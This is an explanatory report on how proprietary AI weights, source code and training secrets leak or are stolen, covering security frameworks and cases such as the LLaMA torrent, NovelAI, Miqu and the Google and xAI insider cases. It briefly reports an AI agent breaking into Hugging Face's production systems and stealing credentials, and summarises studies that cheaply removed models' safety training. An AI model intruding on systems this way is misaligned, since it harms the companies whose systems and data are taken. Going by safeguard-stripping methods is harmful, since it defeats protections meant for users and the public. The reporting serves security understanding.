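# How Proprietary AI Leaks onto the Public Internet, and What Developers Do About It

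## What AI developers are guarding and what stands in the way

The developer of a proprietary AI model sells the use of it but keeps the model itself private, as Anthropic does with Claude, OpenAI with GPT and Google with Gemini. Customers use the model through a chat application or through an API, which lets their own software send requests to it. The model stays on machines that the developer or a cloud company controls. The business depends on keeping the model secret continuously. A single copy on the public internet ends that secrecy, because strangers can duplicate a file much faster than anyone can find and delete the duplicates.

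Between 2022 and late 2026, private material leaked from AI companies in several ways. How much a company lost each time depended mostly on what leaked.

### What there is to steal

The most valuable thing a developer guards is the file containing a model's weights, the vast set of numbers that training adjusts until the model's answers are good. Whoever holds the file can run the model without its developer. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) put weights first because they condense all the expensive computing, data and research behind a model. It cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival who wants to reproduce the weights honestly has to pay for all of that again, while a thief needs only the model's architecture (the plan of how the numbers fit together) and the computing to run it, which RAND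 put at under half a cent for about 750 words. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the file.

Source code is the software a company uses to train and serve its models. Stealing it doesn't provide a working model, but it does show how the company builds its systems, and it may reveal security flaws or a password that a programmer left in the code. Code becomes outdated as the company rewrites it, but people still trade it. When code from the French developer Mistral went on sale in September 2026, Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, noted that it closely resembled a leak from that May. Mistral denied that anyone had broken in again.

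Developers also guard unpublished training methods, which people in the field call algorithmic secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the RAND study, defines them broadly as any technique or know-how that materially improves an AI system. Such methods matter a great deal because about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing that a language model needed for a given level of performance. They are also very hard to protect. A method exists in code, documents, chat messages and the heads of the people who use it, and some of the best ones are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

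Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A spy who obtained the technique before it was published would have had no model to run, but could have improved every model they trained from then on. The researchers therefore rate certain secrets as, in some respects, more valuable than any single model. That seems right for a large company or a rival state. It does not hold for the far larger number of people who could run a stolen model but never train one. A stolen weight file also reveals some of the methods used to make the model.

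Developers hold both training data and user data. RAND points out that much of the training data was never exclusively theirs, since they often scrape it from public sources or buy it from brokers. User data consists of customers' prompts and the model's answers. A thief learns little from it about building AI but may learn a lot about the customers, who bear most of the harm.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that a system accepts as proof of permission. They are valuable only because they can give access to all the other assets. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even the weakest class of attacker could exploit an exposed credential. That class is roughly one person with limited professional skill, several days and up to $1,000 to spend.

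### Why leaked weights are the worst case

A developer that hosts its own model can watch incoming requests, close abusive accounts, and fix a fault for every user at once, but it cannot do any of this for a copy on somebody else's computer.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but many of these safeguards sit in the weights, where a thief could strip them out and pass the altered model on, as Gekker, Steratore and colleagues point out in *AI Security Priorities* (2026). Researchers have done this cheaply with open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. It also reviews one in which Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's protections without holding its weights, by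 using the developer's own customisation service, though a developer can shut such a service down.

Once weights leak, no one can take them back. A company can send a takedown notice, which is a formal demand, usually under copyright law, that a website remove copied material. Large hosts such as GitHub and Hugging Face can then delete what they hold. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the *International AI Safety Report* that such deletions deter many casual users. Determined users can still find a copy that someone stored at home or posted elsewhere. Some people are now trying to make deletion impossible. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* offers open models through peer-to-peer links, which let users download files from one another's computers, so there is no central host to receive a notice. The site shares models that their developers released on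 purpose, but the same technique would work equally well for stolen ones.

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. RAND had earlier counted one leading model that had leaked irreversibly, and arguably two, but in both cases (Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024) the developer had already given the weights to outsiders, so nobody had to break in. The absence of documented thefts is limited reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public.

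### Access controls, licences and internal security

Access controls determine who can open what. Examples include logins, lists of approved staff, and keys that expire after a week. Bengio and colleagues divide access to a model into levels. At the lowest level, nobody outside the company can use the model. At higher levels, people can use it through an application, then an API, then an API that also lets them customise it, and near the top they can download the weights. Gated release means giving the model or its weights only to approved people or organisations. These controls keep out anyone without permission and reduce the number of people the developer has to trust. They can't verify that the person typing a password is its owner, or detect what an approved person intends. Once an approved person has downloaded a file, the developer's access controls no longer protect that copy.

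Licences and contracts deter people whom the developer can identify and sue, so they are most useful against employees and business partners, but they don't prevent files from being copied. Even the threat of a lawsuit may be weaker than the documents suggest. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), a law article, argues that developers probably own no copyright in their weights, because copyright protects human authorship and a training run produced the numbers. Developers would then have to rely on contract law, which binds only the people who agreed to the contract. The person a developer most wants to sue may be a stranger who found the file on a forum and agreed to nothing. The article advises developers to put more of their effort into technical measures.

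Internal security makes copying difficult for someone already inside, through limits on outgoing network traffic, isolation between systems, monitoring, and locked rooms. These measures protect weights better than any other secret a developer holds. The largest models' files run to terabytes, so an attempt to copy them out is easy to notice, and RAND observes that most staff who use a model never need to read the whole file. The same measures are less effective at protecting an idea in an engineer's head. Strong security also slows research and may still fail against the best attackers. RAND grades security on five levels, SL1 to SL5, by how capable an attacker the developer could withstand, and Gekker and colleagues judge that no company can counter the threat from nation-states on its own.

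### From the training cluster to the customer

An OpenAI model that reaches its customers through Amazon passes through a surprising number of hands.

A model begins on a training cluster, a large group of linked computers. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes research systems built on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, so an outside supplier is involved from the start. Researchers also need access to the model to do their work. OpenAI required several people to approve any access to the storage that holds sensitive weights, and it made that access expire. It also blocked outgoing network traffic by default, except to listed destinations. OpenAI added that research sometimes requires exceptions, which other safeguards compensate for.

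Some training runs at this stage let the model execute code or use online tools, which gives developers a reason to connect an otherwise isolated cluster to the internet. In the summer of 2026, after a security incident involving Hugging Face, OpenAI paused such runs in its research clusters. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the safeguards that followed: stronger isolation for any code that a model writes, and network controls designed so that one compromised component does not by itself open a way to the internet or to other internal networks. The work was costly and delayed research.

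Next, the finished model goes out to the servers that answer customers. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for scrambling how weights sit in a chip's memory, treats this as a high-risk stage. The developer now runs the model on rented chips in shared data centres, in many places at once, and the file stays the same through millions of requests, so an attacker has time. Bedrock, Amazon's service for selling access to other companies' models, adds another handover. According to *Data protection*, a page of documentation from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, the developer delivers the model and Amazon copies the software for running and training it into accounts that Amazon's team operates, one per developer in each region. The developer cannot enter these accounts, which keeps customers' prompts there private from the developer but leaves it relying on Amazon's staff and controls to guard the copy.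 When OpenAI wrote in 2025 about hosting its models in other countries, it insisted on approving everyone with access to them and acknowledged that certain models might not suit certain sites.

The customer's own data also travels in the other direction, to the supplier. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* provides for keeping traffic for up to 30 days. For most OpenAI models, this covers traffic that an automated filter has flagged, while for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 it covers all traffic. According to AWS's *Data retention*, some developers also make review by people at Amazon a condition of using their models. These measures are meant to catch abuse, but they also create a store of private conversations at a supplier whose employees may read them. The customer also holds an API key, and its safety depends on the customer's own habits.

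### The ways out

RAND lists 38 methods by which an attacker could get at model weights, from guessing a password to seizing the building by military force. The last step, copying protected material out of the systems meant to hold it, is called exfiltration. Most of the methods are forms of outside intrusion, in which someone without permission gets in. The intruder may trick an employee into giving up a password, or tamper with software that the company gets from a supplier. A better-equipped intruder may use a zero-day, a software flaw that has no fix because the software's maker does not yet know about it.

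Insiders are employees, contractors or others who already have legitimate access and misuse it for money, out of a grievance, or under pressure from someone else. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about much else, but they generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

Accidental publication can expose material without any theft. Someone sets a storage folder to public, or ships a file that should have been left out, and anyone who looks can find the material. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list misconfiguration, like exposed credentials, among the weaknesses that attackers of every level can exploit, because the defender made the mistake and the finder needs no skill.

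Copying a model through its API differs from the other leaks because no protected file moves. In a process known as distillation, a rival asks the model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers, and the second model picks up some of the first one's abilities. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that US security agencies accused six China-based companies of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. A network rule that blocks a terabyte file doesn't prevent distillation, because the answers are the product the developer intends to send out.

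Misuse of approved access involves people to whom the developer has chosen to give access. A researcher might receive weights under a gated release and pass them on, or someone at a supplier might lend out a login. The law may treat such a person much like a dishonest employee, but this misuse is harder for the developer's security staff to guard against because the file or account is on machines they do not run and cannot monitor.

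## The LLaMA leak of 2023 and the limits of a licence

On 24 February 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). At the time, OpenAI and Google let outsiders use their newest models only through an application or an API, whereas Meta gave the model files to people it approved. According to the terms quoted in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta would decide case by case on requests from academics, people in government and civil society, and industry laboratories, and its licence allowed only non-commercial research. About a week after the announcement, anyone could download the models.

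People wanted the LLaMA models because they were very good for their size. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, LLaMA matched or beat much larger models on standard tests, including Google's PaLM with its 540 billion parameters. A smaller model needs less memory, so a hobbyist might be able to run it at home.

### From approved download to public torrent

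On Friday 3 March a user of the anonymous message board 4chan posted a torrent, or peer-to-peer link, for LLaMA. Someone then proposed on Meta's GitHub page that the company add the torrent to its download instructions. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* took this as mockery of the application process.

Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who publishes on GitHub as shawwn, described what happened next in an interview he later posted in full. The torrent was going to take more than 16 hours, so he looked through the files already downloaded. One of them contained the download link Meta had sent to the leaker, and it still worked. He was experimenting with the model within about half an hour. He told everyone about the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours. Presser then spent 90 minutes copying the files to a Cloudflare storage service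 that charges nothing for outgoing data and pointing his download script at the new copy. According to SourcePulse's *llama-dl*, an index entry for the script, the whole set came to 219 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap external drive.

When a file is taken from a company's own servers without permission, the company can search its logs for whoever copied it. But the LLaMA files were on the machines of everyone Meta had approved, which Meta could not inspect, and each approval added another possible source of a leak. If all the recipients had the same files, Meta could not have told from the weights whose copy had reached 4chan.

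The leaker probably lost that protection by leaving the link in the torrent. Presser guessed that Meta had generated a separate link for each recipient, and he said he would be shocked if the company didn't go through its list and find the match. A match would identify only the account that received the link, and a colleague with access to the same folder could have made the torrent. Meta does not appear to have named anyone publicly.

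Finding the leaker wouldn't have stopped the model from circulating, since everyone who finished the torrent could supply the file to others. The approval process controlled only who got the model directly from Meta, and after that Meta relied on the licence, which 4chan's users had never signed.

### Meta's response

Meta acknowledged to Vice that some people had tried to get around the approval process, and it didn't deny the leak. It said that "the current release strategy allows us to balance responsibility and openness". Fortune (2023) reported that the company would keep its open research practices.

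Meta also began sending takedown notices. Within days of the leak, GitHub had taken down one user's LLaMA repository at Meta's request, and Clément Delangue, chief executive of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, was warning people not to upload the weights. The notice with the widest reach came on 20 March, when OpSec Online, a firm writing for Meta (2023), named a single repository, Presser's llama-dl. It held a script that fetched the weights from elsewhere, which is presumably why the firm complained of "facilitating the downloading" as well as hosting. The firm added that, judging by a sample, most of the copies made by other users infringed just as much. GitHub accepted this and applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network.

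That one letter led to many deletions, which must have made the weights harder to find for anyone who relied on GitHub, but it did not affect the torrent.

Some users also disputed Meta's right to send the notice. The US law behind such notices, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, protects a host from liability if it promptly removes material a copyright owner complains about. The uploader may send a counter-notice, and the host then restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues. The index SourcePulse still listed llama-dl long afterwards, with more than 4,000 GitHub bookmarks. This suggests that GitHub restored the repository, though the listing doesn't prove it.

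### Whether anyone owns the numbers

A takedown notice relies on a copyright, and nobody has established that model weights can be copyrighted. One objection is that weights have no human author. Opponents of Meta's notice raised others in 2023. Copyright does not cover facts, ideas or functional methods, and they argued that a model contains little else. They also pointed out that Meta had trained LLaMA on publicly available data, but this is a weaker objection because much publicly available material is still under copyright.

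Meta's best reply would probably be that its engineers made creative choices about the data, design and training. Those choices took skill and a great deal of money, but money and effort do not create a copyright in the United States, as the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a case about a telephone directory. Meta would have to show that the finished weights reflect its engineers' choices in a form that a court would recognise as expression. No court appears to have ruled on this.

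The nearest decision came in a lawsuit by a group of authors, including the novelist Michael Chabon, who sued Meta for training LLaMA on their books. They argued, among other things, that the models were themselves unauthorised adaptations of those books. Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in California, found the theories implausible and granted Meta's motion to dismiss in November 2023, according to Knowing Machines' *Chabon v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. The ruling concerned the authors' rights and did not decide whether Meta owned any rights in LLaMA.

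Meta was in an awkward position. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* passed on a Business Insider report that Meta had used copyright to protect its own model while arguing against copyright law for everyone else. A company can logically claim both that the law lets it train on books without a licence and that it owns the resulting model, but I doubt any company would want to make both arguments to the same judge.

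Notices tend to work without anyone answering the legal question. When representatives of a company called Slingshot AI complained about a repository on Hugging Face, the staff member pierric told the uploader in *Legal issue(s)* that Hugging Face has to remove access once it receives such a notice. In 2026 the Heretic Free Software Project, which publishes altered versions of open models, withdrew everything it had derived from Meta's Llama models after hearing from a firm representing Meta, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*. The basis may not have been copyright, since Llama's licence contains restrictions of its own and the specific claims were not fully public, according to AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project*. Heretic also set up a mirror of its software in Germany and began work on keeping its other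 models available without depending on any one provider.

### What people built

The first users of the leaked model were disappointed. Presser traced the poor results to Meta's sample code for generating text. Its default settings made the model's word choices too random and did not discourage repetition, so LLaMA kept repeating itself. He changed the settings and found the output close to that of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

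Hardware was less of an obstacle than people might have expected. *Runaway LLaMA* describes one user who ran the 65-billion-parameter model on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that Presser said cost about $2 an hour to rent. The programmer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a MacBook. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, turned the same version into a chatbot for the messaging service Discord, and people prompted it to produce hate speech. Researchers at Stanford trained a LLaMA model to follow instructions and called it Alpaca.

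Not all of this resulted from the leak. Ortega said that he had downloaded his copy legitimately. The Stanford team held back Alpaca's weights while it discussed the matter with Meta, which is how the licence was supposed to work. *Runaway LLaMA* concludes that conscientious researchers would go on obeying Meta's terms, while people with bad intentions would use the leaked files. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution made much the same complaint to CyberScoop, saying that the model was still relatively closed to the general public but "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out".

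### The senators' questions

In a letter dated 6 June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley told Mark Zuckerberg that LLaMA's appearance on BitTorrent had been regrettable but predictable (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, 2023). Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee and Hawley was its senior Republican. They put the word "leak" in quotation marks and wrote that Meta should have known the model would spread widely, given how little protected the release.

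The senators asked nine questions and wanted answers by 15 June. The first was whether Meta had assessed the risk of the model reaching unauthorised people, with more pointed follow-ups about how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, what safeguards it had used against onward sharing, and whom it had consulted. The senators then asked what Meta had done since the leak to limit the damage, including any takedown notices; what it had done in training to prevent abuse; and whether it had changed its policies on sharing models. They also asked about alternatives such as an API or a restricted environment run by Meta, when Meta thought a model too capable to release, and how it weighed such risks in general. The last two questions concerned Meta's use of its customers' personal data in AI research.

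One alternative, an API, would have let many researchers study the model's answers without giving any of them a file to pass on. But it would also have prevented some of the research Meta wanted to encourage. The senators conceded that full access permits testing and joint development that closed systems do not readily allow.

The senators' evidence of danger was weaker. They reported that ChatGPT refused to write a note asking someone for money while pretending to be their son, but LLaMA wrote it. This shows that Meta had released a model with little or no training in refusal, but not that the leak had led to fraud. The senators acknowledged that the full scope of abuse remained to be seen. The uses they cited included automated conversations on the dating app Tinder.

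Meta does not appear to have published its answers.

### Llama 2 and the influence of the leak

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 and largely gave up on controlling who could get it. Applicants still had to fill in a form and accept a licence. But according to Meta's instructions, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, those who applied through Hugging Face could expect access to every model of a version within an hour, which leaves little time for vetting. Download links from Meta expired after 24 hours or a certain number of downloads. The new licence permitted most commercial use, with exceptions for companies with very many users.

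No direct evidence that the leak caused the change, such as a statement or internal document from Meta, has become public. The company was already leaning towards openness before the leak. In February it had described LLaMA as an effort at "further democratizing access" to AI research, and the senators noted in June that Meta's chief AI scientist considered open models key to the company's commercial success.

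Still, the leak left Meta with less to lose from an open release. The first LLaMA was already out, and outsiders were improving it for free. Another approval list would have offered little protection, since the first had worked for only a week. This plausibly made an open release easier to argue for inside the company. Meta made its public case for open weights later, and its commitment to them has varied since. When it released Muse Glimmer under a standard open-source licence in September 2026, Willison (2026) welcomed the release as a return to open weights.

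### NovelAI: an intruder takes the models

LLaMA was not the first model to leak this way. Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI, reportedly appeared on 4chan in August 2022, shortly before its planned public release. Stability AI lost little from the leak, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* reports that users made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with the model.

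The company behind NovelAI, a subscription service for generating stories and images, had much more to lose. In October 2022 an intruder got into its private code repositories and took source code and models, which other people then shared online. The company's access controls had failed. It had never approved the intruder as a recipient, so the intruder had no licence to break and the company had no list of recipients to search.

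The company, Anlatan (2022), was still trying to get copies removed at the end of November. In a takedown notice to GitHub, it complained of a repository that linked to its leaked software and contained part of the code that ran its service. Anlatan wrote that it had now caught the same user distributing its model and code twice. It also listed 23 further copies that other users had made. Before disabling anything, GitHub gave the owners of some or all of the repositories a chance to make changes. Anlatan could get links removed this way, but each notice covered only the repositories it listed.

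### Miqu: a customer's employee leaks a model

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. The model came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one benchmark, and people speculated that its name stood for "Mistral quantized". Quantising a model means storing its numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware.

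They were right about Mistral. In a post on 31 January, the company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" (TechBriefly, 2024). The model was an old one that Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2 to start work quickly with a few selected customers. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer recognise its own model. Mensch didn't say whether the watermark had led Mistral to the customer.

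Mistral had relied on a business partner to control the partner's own staff, and that control failed. Mistral had only a few customers to consider, so it had far fewer suspects than Meta and had an explanation within days. This didn't help it recover the model, and users soon converted the compressed files back into a format suitable for further training.

Mensch went to the page where the leaker had posted the model and suggested that they "might consider attribution". VentureBeat found this hilarious, and The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported no sign that the company planned to have the model removed. In the discussion, *Might consider attribution*, some users urged Mistral to release the original version as well. Another user was furious with them and pointed out that the model was stolen and Mistral had generously left it alone.

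Mistral could be relaxed about its leak because the model was old, the company said it had made good progress since, and the leak advertised the company's abilities to the people it wanted to impress. A copyright claim might also have been awkward, since Mistral had built the model on Meta's weights. NovelAI could not be as relaxed, because the intruder had taken the product it was selling at the time.

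### Has anyone confirmed a theft of weights?

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights. That is consistent with the LLaMA and miqu leaks if theft means taking a file without permission to have it.

The NovelAI case is much harder to reconcile with the statement. An intruder took the models from private repositories. In a notice that GitHub published, Anlatan then swore under penalty of perjury that a user was distributing its model and had never had permission to enter the repository the code came from. That looks like public confirmation from the victim, three years before the cut-off date.

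The statement can be defended if read narrowly. Bengio and colleagues were writing about general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and mainly about risks from the most advanced ones. NovelAI was a small company that had made its image models by further training the freely available Stable Diffusion. The company also disclosed little in its notice about which files the intruder took. The statement therefore holds for the leading general-purpose models but is too broad as a claim about all model weights.

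The words "publicly documented" also exclude breaches that companies keep quiet about, as they often do. In early 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of its technology. OpenAI told its staff and board that April, but the public learned of it only from the press in 2024, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024). The music company Suno had a breach in November 2025, just before the cut-off, and said nothing publicly. The story came out only when the hacker shared what they had found, according to Nialler9's *Suno hack alleges the AI music generator scraped Youtube, Deezer, podcasts*. Neither account mentions stolen weights, but a company that lost its weights would have even more reason to stay silent.

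The best-known incidents of 2026 have not added a confirmed case:

- In May, hackers took 450 repositories from Mistral. OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026) lists source code and training data among the contents and does not mention weights.
- The group that reached Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without permission used the model but did not steal it wholesale, according to *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation*.
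- The US agencies' warning in September, which eSecurity Planet covered, concerned distillation, not stolen weights.

The July breach of Hugging Face leaves more room for doubt. An AI agent broke into part of the company's production systems over a weekend and stole cloud and other internal credentials. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the company had seen no evidence of tampering with public models. That does not rule out copying, including of the private models Hugging Face stores for its customers. A smaller theft elsewhere could easily have gone unreported.

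Even a developer that suspected a theft might struggle to prove it, because a thief can alter the weights before using them. *Membership is Ownership (2026)* proposes a test for image generators of the kind NovelAI lost. The owner keeps confidential evidence connected with the original model. A court or other judge then examines the original, the suspect model and several unrelated public models, using the public models to learn what results to expect from a model that was not stolen. The test is meant for cases where the thief has trained the stolen model further, compressed it or removed parts of it. But the judge needs the weights of both the original and the suspect model, and a thief who offers the model only through an API has no reason to hand them over.

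## Insiders: the Google and xAI cases

Employees can take a company's secrets without having to get past the barriers that keep outsiders out. The best-documented public case is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who took documents about the machines that train the company's models. A jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets in January 2026. A second case is much less settled. In a lawsuit, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accuses its former engineer Xuechen Li of taking its source code. Neither case is known to involve model weights.

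### What Ding took

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the systems that link thousands of chips to train one large model. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the secrets he stole covered Google's AI chips (Tensor Processing Units, or TPUs), its systems built on graphics processors, its custom network cards, and the software that makes them work as a single supercomputer. The documents would help a company that had the money for chips and wanted to avoid some of the engineering, but nobody could run Gemini with them.

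He copied text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files, and uploaded them to a Google Drive folder in his personal account, according to The Wire China, which drew on trial testimony. On 21 May 2022 he converted 129 files this way. By the following spring he had transferred 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors alleged that 105 of the documents were trade secrets.

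Ding was looking for work in China over the same period. In June 2022 a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month, and he accepted while keeping his job at Google. He resigned from Rongshu in April 2023 and founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build large clusters of AI chips. That November he pitched the company to investors in Beijing with a slide in which he claimed credit for Google's computing platform and promised to "replicate and upgrade it".

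### How Google missed it

Google's software had logged Ding's activity, but it recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day from company devices. A filter that correctly dismissed 99.9% of them would still leave 6,000 a day to investigate. Google also used a tool that looked for signs that a document was confidential, such as the author's name or the internal folder it came from. Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, testified that Ding's copying and pasting had removed these signs.

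Ding had also given his employee badge to an intern, who swiped it so that he seemed to be at the office while he was in China. His laptop's network address should have revealed that he was away, but Google didn't compare it with the badge records.

Google nearly caught Ding in early December 2023, when its security staff noticed that he had uploaded 66 files. Some contained information about employees, so the staff suspected that he was planning to leave and recruit his colleagues. Bradley Fuller, an investigator, interviewed him by video on 8 December. Ding said he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files. Fuller closed the case without knowing about the other documents. According to the Justice Department's timeline, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, so he must have done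 this after signing the statement.

A few days later, somebody outside Google told the company about the presentation in Beijing. Security suspended Ding's access within about an hour. The next morning he deleted thousands of PDFs from his work laptop before Google locked it, but the logs recorded the deletions. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, one day before he was due to fly to Beijing. Before the tip, Google had found only a small part of the theft and accepted Ding's word about the rest, so The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* overstates the company's role when it credits Google with detecting the theft.

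### The trial, and the charge that failed

Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of trade-secret theft. By 2025 they had expanded the charges to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison per count, compared with 10 for theft. To convict someone of it, prosecutors must prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls.

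Ding pleaded not guilty. His lawyer, Lora Krsulich, told the jury that he had taken personal notes to remember his own work, and that Google and the government were treating a breach of company rules as a crime. Prosecutors had no evidence that he had sent the files to anyone, or even opened them after uploading them to his account. The defence also disputed whether the documents were trade secrets. Its expert, Steve Novak, found it very implausible that anyone could use them to rebuild all or part of Google's system.

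Novak's point is relevant to how much Google lost, but it doesn't settle whether Ding committed theft. A document can be worth a lot to a competitor without being a complete set of instructions. The jury took less than three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts.

Judge Vince Chhabria, who had also handled the authors' lawsuit over LLaMA, ruled before the trial that prosecutors did not need to show that a foreign government had sponsored the theft, Courthouse News reported. After the verdict he was more troubled by the dates, because Ding had finished uploading the files in April 2023 and the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from that autumn. Prosecutors replied that Ding had planned such partnerships all along, and that the download in December was part of the same crime. Chhabria answered that they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft.

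On 20 August 2026 he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts (Miller, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*). The theft convictions stood, although he described the theft in his ruling as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) also reports a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution, slightly more than the annual base salary Rongshu had offered him. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* (MLex). In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities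 tied to him, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026).

Google may have recovered more than Meta or NovelAI did. Ding seems to have kept the files to himself, and the FBI had a warrant for his devices before he could leave the country. But nobody can prove that no other copy exists, and Ding may remember some of what the files contained.

### xAI's claims against Xuechen Li

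Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers, and he helped train its Grok models. xAI's *Complaint* (2025), filed that August, alleges that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on 25 July 2025. On the same day he received the last of about $7 million from selling his xAI shares. He resigned three days later to join OpenAI. On 1 August, his last day, he signed a certificate stating that he had returned everything.

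xAI says that it discovered the copying on 11 August, in a routine review of logs from software meant to prevent such transfers. That was 17 days after the alleged upload and ten days after Li had left.

According to xAI's complaint, Li met the company's lawyers on 14 and 15 August with his own criminal lawyer present. He admitted, both in the meetings and in a handwritten statement, that he had taken the files and tried to hide it by deleting logs, renaming files and compressing them. Li then agreed to let xAI's experts search his accounts, but the company says he had changed the password to the most important one and claimed not to remember the new one. This is only xAI's account, though a court can examine the handwritten statement.

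The court has decided much less. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), issued on 2 September, required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for up to 14 days. It also barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI had confirmed that its files were gone. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported that Li's lawyer had conceded that some order would follow, but worried that parts of it would force Li to incriminate himself. Judge Rita Lin therefore allowed Li to object to the search on that ground. A temporary restraining order keeps things as they are while a case proceeds, and this one was due to expire on 7 October unless the judge or the parties extended it.

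The law firm Beck Reed Riden, in a series of posts on the litigation collected with *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, reports that the FBI searched Li's home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued. The authorities told him he was the subject of a criminal investigation, which is not the same as a charge. OpenAI withdrew its job offer. No court appears to have ruled on whether Li is liable to xAI.

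### What the law protects when people change jobs

xAI relies on trade-secret law to protect nearly everything it makes, including model weights. This avoids the problem with copyright, because a trade secret needs no human author. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because others do not know it. The owner can then sue anyone who acquires it by improper means, such as theft or breaking a duty of confidence, or who discloses or uses it after getting it that way.

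The requirement of reasonable measures gives companies a legal reason to document their security. xAI's complaint lists background checks, training, disk encryption and compliance with two security standards. Those measures may help satisfy a judge, but most would do little to stop an engineer from uploading files he has permission to open.

Suing the new employer is harder. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired at least eight xAI employees to get xAI's secrets. The suit named Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, whom xAI accused of copying source code to his own device with AirDrop, Apple's wireless file transfer. OpenAI answered that before joining, Fraiture had deleted whatever he downloaded, and that OpenAI had never acquired or used anything belonging to xAI.

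Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026, finding that xAI had described what its employees did before they joined OpenAI but not what OpenAI did. xAI's own success against Li contributed to this difficulty, because he never started at OpenAI and so there was no basis for inferring that OpenAI had used anything he took. xAI asked for six months to investigate further, which OpenAI called an attempt to "bully" former employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). Lin refused the request, and in June she dismissed an amended version of the suit for good. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that she found that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft.

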